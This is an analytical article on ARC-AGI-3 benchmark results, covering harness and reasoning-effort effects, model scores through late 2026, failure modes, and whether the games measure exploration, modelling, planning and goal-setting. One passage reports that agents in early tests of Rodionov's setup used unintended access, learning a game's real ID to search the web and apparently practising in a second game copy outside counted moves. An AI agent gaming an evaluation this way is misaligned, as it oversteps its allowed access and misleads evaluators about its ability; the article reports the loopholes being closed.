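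Astra has six settings for how much it reasons before a reply, and the Foundation ran all of them on the semi-private set.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
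| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The amount of reasoning changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness but hardly affects it with the Provider Adapter harness. One likely reason is that a model that has to work out the game again on every turn benefits from thinking longer, while a model that remembers its conclusions only has to apply them. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

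Oddly, the bottom two rows show that Astra scored twice as much with the Standard harness when reasoning was switched off as it did at low effort. OpenAI's account of the problem suggests that with hidden reasoning off, a model may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness carries to the next turn. At low effort, it may do that thinking in hidden reasoning, which is then lost. The Foundation doesn't discuss this, and one run at each setting isn't enough to confirm it.

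The no-reasoning row also gives some evidence about which of OpenAI's two settings matters more. In that row, the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra produces no hidden reasoning when reasoning is off, the adapter has none to preserve, so most of the gain would have to come from better handling of old frames and replies. Testing each setting on its own would answer the question more directly.

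Better memory also made the test cheaper and faster. The Foundation compared the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved with both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the small units of text that providers charge for, and were about 3.7 times as fast by total recorded time.

All 12 Astra runs cost more than the $10,000 limit that ARC Prize's testing policy sets for a single run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that it shows only systems that cost less than this limit. Enforcing it would have affected the Standard harness most, because a model that doesn't retain its reasoning has to generate it again, which adds to the cost.

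### The record so far

The Foundation measured all the following scores on the 55 semi-private games. For scores from before September, it used the official harness of the time, which had no separate name.

| Listed in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% | – |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% | – |
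| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.10% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness not stated) |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

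The two scores for May come from ddxgz's blog post about the Foundation's analysis, *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. The order of the models in the first six rows means little, because one perfectly played game is worth 1.8% of the total and the best of these scores amounts to about a quarter of a game. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at high effort, so it might have scored higher than 30.16% with more reasoning.

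The last three Standard scores come from Faisal's report on the results that the Foundation released on 4 December. The scores in the other column match the Foundation's own list, which has 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.46% for Gemini 4 Argon. The list also has 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. It can't be used to check the Standard scores, because it gives only one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't name the harness. It also shows a jump from 30.16% for Opus 5 to 99.95% for GPT-6 without noting that the test conditions changed in between.

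OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. News reports compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the comparison without mentioning the harnesses. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a gain of 55 points in two months.

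### Which condition is fairer

The Foundation's policy is to give people and AI the same testing procedure, but the two work with different kinds of memory. The people in its study had no scratch pad, though they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. A model in the Standard harness can write unlimited notes but loses any reasoning it doesn't write down.

The Provider Adapter harness is therefore closer to the human test, and its scores are better for judging whether a model learns a game as efficiently as a person. The two tests still differ because a model can reread its exact earlier reasoning and frames until the provider's software replaces them with a summary, whereas people remember only the gist from the start.

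ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information a player needs, and that a future general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with this harness, so high scores are possible. But a low score doesn't show that a model can't learn the games. At low effort, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness and 98.0% with the adapter, and the lower score seems to be mostly due to poor note-taking.

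The Standard harness is better suited to comparing companies' models than the adapters are. Each provider designs its own memory features, so an adapter score reflects both the model and the software, and the Foundation can't inspect all of that software. The best models' adapter scores are also now so close that they hardly distinguish the models.

Still, the same harness can lower some models' scores more than others'. OpenAI trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, so training may have done little to teach them to put their conclusions in a visible reply. Gemini 4 Argon scores 48 points lower with the Standard harness than with the adapter, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points lower. If the listed score for Claude Fable 5.2 also comes from the adapter, its drop is only about 17 points. In that case, GPT-6.2 leads with the adapter and Fable leads with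 the Standard harness. A customer choosing between the two would normally get the provider's memory features along with the model, so the adapter scores would be more useful to them.

The Foundation had expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside providers' products. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. This began as software that outside researchers built around GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1. Retained reasoning and compaction were already part of such products by July, which makes it hard to dismiss them as outside help. They also fit Chollet's rule that general settings are acceptable if a provider offers them to all its customers.

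For now, the Foundation's official conditions allow a provider's memory features but no added tools. The Foundation also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run its own code. It credits those results to the model and its tools together, because the human testers had no code interpreter.

The ARC Prize competition has no such restriction. Frieder's agents, which use a much smaller open-source language model on a single graphics card, scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, a little above GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% with the Standard harness. These scores don't show that the smaller model is the better learner, because they come from different tests and Frieder prepared the agents for this type of game.

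## Whether the games measure exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning

The ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to test four abilities, but RHAE is a single number, so a low score doesn't show which of them a model lacks. Recordings of play are more informative because they show what a player tried and often what a model wrote about its reasons. They are good evidence that the games test modelling. The evidence on exploration and planning is harder to interpret, and "goal-setting" seems to be the wrong name for what the players do.

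### Three ways to fail

ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs, which were all the recorded play by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on the public games. The reviewers wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. They describe three common failures.

In the most common failure, the model notices what an action does but misses the rule behind it. In cd82, for instance, Opus never connected turning the container with applying paint, and it scored 0%. In cn04, it had found the right way to rotate and place a piece by move 23, but it then tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by move 60 it was treating changes in the top row as progress.

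Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 took ls20 for Breakout and spent its moves trying to play Breakout. Its error was to choose those moves based on a visual resemblance. Comparing a new game to a known one isn't always a mistake, since Liu and colleagues found such comparisons in many successful runs by people and AI agents.

The third failure is to win a level for the wrong reason, as Opus did in ka59. Its first win seemed to confirm its false theory of what a click does, and in the second level it turned that theory into a rule to click each target to fill it. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) reports the same failure in an early version of its own agent, which won the first level of wa30 with a theory about pushable boxes and then failed the second by relying on it.

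The two models in the review tended to go wrong in different ways. Opus settled on a theory quickly and acted on it, even when it was false. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including some correct ones, but often didn't commit to any. In ar25, it identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi.

All three failures are mainly in modelling. The review contains little about planning, probably because the models rarely understood a game well enough for planning to matter. It also doesn't report how often each type of failure occurred. GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the normal test, so the reviewers used a special mode that asked it to describe its thinking more explicitly, which may have changed how it played.

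Poor memory in the official harness may also explain some of these failures. GPT-5.6 Sol finished cd82 once OpenAI turned on its two memory settings. Sol is newer than the two models in the review, so memory may not explain the whole difference. But Wu and colleagues tested Opus 4.7 itself with software that kept a complete record of the game and let the model search it with code. Opus completed 116 of the 183 public levels and scored 46.8%, compared with its official score of 0.18% on the semi-private games.

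### Writing the rules as a program

Many of the most successful agents write down their theory of a game as a program, check it against the moves they have already made, and use it to plan. A simplified version of ar25 shows how this works. Suppose a shape is in column 10, the mirror is in column 20 and the reflection is in column 30. Two rules fit this position:

- Rule A: reflection = 40 − shape
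- Rule B: reflection = 2 × mirror − shape

| Move | Shape | Mirror | Reflection | Rule A predicts | Rule B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shape one cell right | 11 | 20 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Mirror one cell right | 11 | 21 | 31 | 29 | 31 |

Moving the shape doesn't distinguish between the rules, but moving the mirror shows that rule A is wrong. The agent can then use rule B to plan without making any more moves. If the targets are in columns 14 and 38, the mirror has to be halfway between them, in column 26, and the shape in column 14. That takes five moves of the mirror and three of the shape, plus any moves needed to switch between the two.

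The basic method is older than ARC-AGI-3. Rodionov cites WorldCoder, which wrote a Python model of its environment, revised the model when it didn't match experience, and used it to plan. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to work out what counts as winning as well as how the environment responds.

Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, follows these steps closely. The model first decides which objects and variables to track, then writes a function that takes a grid and an action and returns the next grid. A tool checks the function against earlier moves. The agent plans with breadth-first search, which tries every single move in the simulation, then every sequence of two, and so on until one works.

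The Duke University harness, which lets a model use code to search the complete record of a game, gives much less guidance. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *PRO-LONG* that its instructions are about 30 lines long and don't call for a simulation. According to Faisal, this work won first place in the competition's paper track.

With a limit of 500 moves per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on the public games with the record and 24.0% without it. Its score rose as it was given more tools for searching, from 23.1% when it could only read files to 27.2% when it could also search for text patterns and 38.3% when it could also run Python. Deleting its own notes and scripts before every call hardly changed the score, which was 40.7%. The benefit of the record therefore seems to come more from calculating with an exact history than from keeping good notes.

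Rodionov directly tested whether an agent needs to maintain a program that encodes the game's rules. One version of his agent only had to keep a written description of the game, though it could still run short scripts. The other versions had to maintain a program, with added requirements to simplify it and to reproduce every recorded frame exactly. The table shows their scores on the public games.

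| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
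| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

The last two rows come from a later version of the software, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. But checking helped in every row, while requiring the model to write a program often made no difference or lowered the score. A better model usually helped more than any of the requirements. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all 183 levels when it only had to maintain a written description, and it used 41% fewer moves than the human baseline.

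GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on the semi-private games without added tools for running code. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a shorthand for its notes. In s5i5, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms whose lengths the player can change. In wa30, it recorded the player's state as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means that the player was carrying nothing. Astra used these notes much as a program uses variables.

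### The same approach on one graphics card

Tufa Labs won the offline competition with a score of 72.56%, which was too low for the main prize. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, the first eligible agent to score 100% wins $700,000. Faisal reports that nobody has claimed this prize and that Fields Model came second in the competition.

ARC Prize described Tufa Labs' entry, the Duck, as it stood in June, and the final winning version may work differently. A small open model plays by writing Python in a session that stays open during the game. It can view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on part of it. When the conversation gets too long, the software drops the oldest messages. The team found that the model played worse with hand-designed tools than when it was left to improvise.

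Frieder's system runs a larger open model, with 176 billion parameters. It fits the model onto one graphics card by removing parts of the network and storing much of the rest at very low precision. The system doesn't train the model on the test games or use a separate program trained to explore.

An agent that played the 55 hidden games one at a time in the nine hours allowed would have less than ten minutes for each, although Frieder's system runs several sessions at once. Rodionov's agents took a median of nearly four and a half hours per game. The gap between 72.56% and the scores near 100% may therefore be largely due to differences in time and computing power.

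### Exploration

A player has to explore these games because acting is the only way to find out what most of the controls do. But a low move count doesn't clearly show skill at exploring, because the player may have chosen its experiments well, learned more from each result, or planned a shorter route afterwards, and RHAE combines all three.

The searchable record partly separates exploration from modelling. It lets an agent recheck old moves for something it missed, but doesn't show which move to try next. The improvement from 24.0% to 41.2% therefore came largely from making better use of past moves, though better theories probably also led to better experiments. Frieder's agents similarly use short batches of moves to test particular theories. If an agent explores mainly to test its theories, how well it explores depends on how good those theories are.

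The games also differ in how much exploration they need. Fox and colleagues found that the record made little difference in sb26 and cd82, where most of what matters is visible on the current board. It helped much more in g50t, where "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to time several ghosts to hold switches open.

The clearest failures of exploration happen when an agent gets stuck on one idea. One of Rodionov's agents spent 1,008 moves on the first level of sk48, where the human baseline is 61. Another scored 4.8% on r11l, where the same software scored between 48% and 100% with other settings. Rodionov later prompted agents that kept failing a level to consider what they had overlooked and form a new theory. The overall score rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, but that version also had a faster connection to the game, so the prompt may not account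 for the whole increase.

This sort of bad luck strongly affects middling scores. With the searchable record, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% in a single run, but 60.1% when only the best of five runs counted for each game. A single official run can't show whether a model failed a game because it couldn't learn it or because it started with a bad idea.

### Modelling

The evidence that the games test modelling is much stronger. Most failures in the review were failures to find the right rule, and checking proposed rules against the record improved scores in all six of Rodionov's comparisons.

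The levels also test whether a player has separated the general rules from the details of one level. Wu and colleagues examined the files their agents kept as they moved from level to level. Across seven runs, the agents abandoned 74% of the scripts they had written before a level ended. Only 33 of the 630 calls from one script to another involved a script from an earlier level. The agents mostly wrote new scripts, keeping the rules and replacing the details. When one agent moved from the fifth to the sixth level of su15, it kept five functions of its simulator and replaced four, including the one for the winning condition.

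*Continual Harness* reports that 62% of all moves in Karten's system came from saved skills. Although this looks like the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found, the two results don't necessarily conflict. Wu and colleagues counted how often scripts survived into the next level, and an agent can use a saved skill for many moves within one level.

In m0r0, the player controls two markers at once, and the direction that brings them together in the fourth level is reversed in the fifth and again in the sixth. All three agents that used Claude Opus 5 had understood the rule but at first treated the direction as fixed, so they carried the old one into the fifth level. Two of them then rewrote their programs so that they had to supply the direction each time, and they found the right one in the sixth level within a few moves. The third only changed the value in its program, so it was wrong again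 in the sixth.

A high score is good evidence of modelling only if the software stops the agent from getting the rules another way. In early tests of Rodionov's agent, the setup exposed enough information for an agent to learn a game's real ID and search the web. An agent could also start a second copy of the game and practise there without using up counted moves, which would leave it with much less need to build its own model of the game. Rodionov found one clear case of unintended access and one case in which an agent had apparently used a second copy. He then closed these routes and discarded the affected results.

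A program that reproduces every recorded frame may still be wrong about positions the agent hasn't reached, so winning the next level is a better test of the program than reproducing earlier frames.

### Planning

Planning becomes fairly easy for an agent that can run code once it has the right rules. In m0r0, the Duke agent wrote a simulation unprompted and used breadth-first search to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the searchable record. The agent's own achievement was describing the game accurately enough for a standard algorithm to find the route.

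The official tests are better evidence of the model's own planning, because the Foundation gives it no tools for running code. Astra wrote ordered lists of actions in its notes and usually finished levels in fewer moves than people. This suggests that it can plan well in games of this length.

The games also involve no chance, so a plan based on correct rules will always work, and players never have to plan for bad luck. The Foundation's definition of planning includes correcting course when something unexpected happens, but here a surprise always means that the player's understanding of the rules was wrong or incomplete. One of Rodionov's helper programs therefore submits one move at a time and abandons the plan at the first result it didn't predict.

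### Goal-setting

ARC Prize describes goal-setting as the ability to "identify target future states with only sparse rewards". Setting a goal ordinarily means deciding what to pursue, but in ARC-AGI-3 the game's developer has already chosen the goal and the player has to find out what it is. The prompt includes an instruction to win, the software reports how many levels the player has completed, and the game ends with a win or a loss.

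This makes the task a form of modelling. A game has one set of rules for what happens after each action and another for which positions complete a level. The developer fixes both, and the player has to infer them from experience. A player who works out that the symbols in ls20 must match has learned a fact about the game, much like one who works out that the plus sign changes the symbol.

Inferring the goal is still hard and should be considered separately. Every move gives the player some evidence about how the game responds, but in a six-level game the player sees only six successful endings, the last of them when the game is over. Until the first level ends, the player has only visual clues and the knowledge that nothing tried so far has won. Opus's attempt to make shapes overlap in cn04 and GPT-5.5's theory that ls20 was Breakout both involved a false goal as well as false rules.

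The scoring gives little direct weight to working out the goal, because players are most uncertain about it in the first level, which counts least. Working it out is still essential, since a player who never does will usually get stuck early. Wu and colleagues also found that the winning condition often changes between levels, so players may have to revise their idea of the goal later.

An agent may not even need to be told to win. In Wu and colleagues' best run, the prompt described the controls without saying that the game had an objective or that the player controlled anything. Claude Opus 5 completed every public level and scored 99.95%. This may not show that the model chose its own goal, because the score still rose whenever it completed a level, and a model that has read about thousands of games would probably conclude that it should make the score go up.

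The Foundation could reasonably defend the term "goal-setting" by replying that players set many smaller goals. In ls20, a player might decide to investigate the plus sign, refill the bar, or test whether a wall is solid. The game doesn't dictate these choices, and good players make better ones. But these smaller goals are all means to winning. Choosing among them is also hard to distinguish from exploration and planning, and the score doesn't measure it separately.

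To measure how much difficulty the hidden goal adds, researchers could tell half of a group of new players, human or AI, how to win each level and let them discover everything else. If the informed players needed far fewer moves than the others, inferring the goal would be a large part of the challenge, but if they needed about as many, the games would mostly test knowledge of the mechanics.

The Foundation has also used more accurate language. After Astra's result, ARC Prize wrote that the benchmark had required AI to "achieve goals without specific instructions". Faisal reports that in December the organisers listed "goal acquisition", along with planning, memory and exploration, among the abilities that ARC-AGI-3 shares with recent mathematical work, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. That proof also had a fixed goal, but the mathematician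 knew it from the start.

### Invention and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. After Astra's result, it said it was looking into how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves.

According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It targets what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger likewise describe the benchmark's subject as open-ended innovation.

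Invention will be harder to score automatically. In ARC-AGI-3, the software can detect a win because the developer wrote the winning condition in advance, and people's move counts set the standard for efficiency. If an agent invents something useful that its testers hadn't thought of, the testers will need another way to recognise it and judge how good it is.
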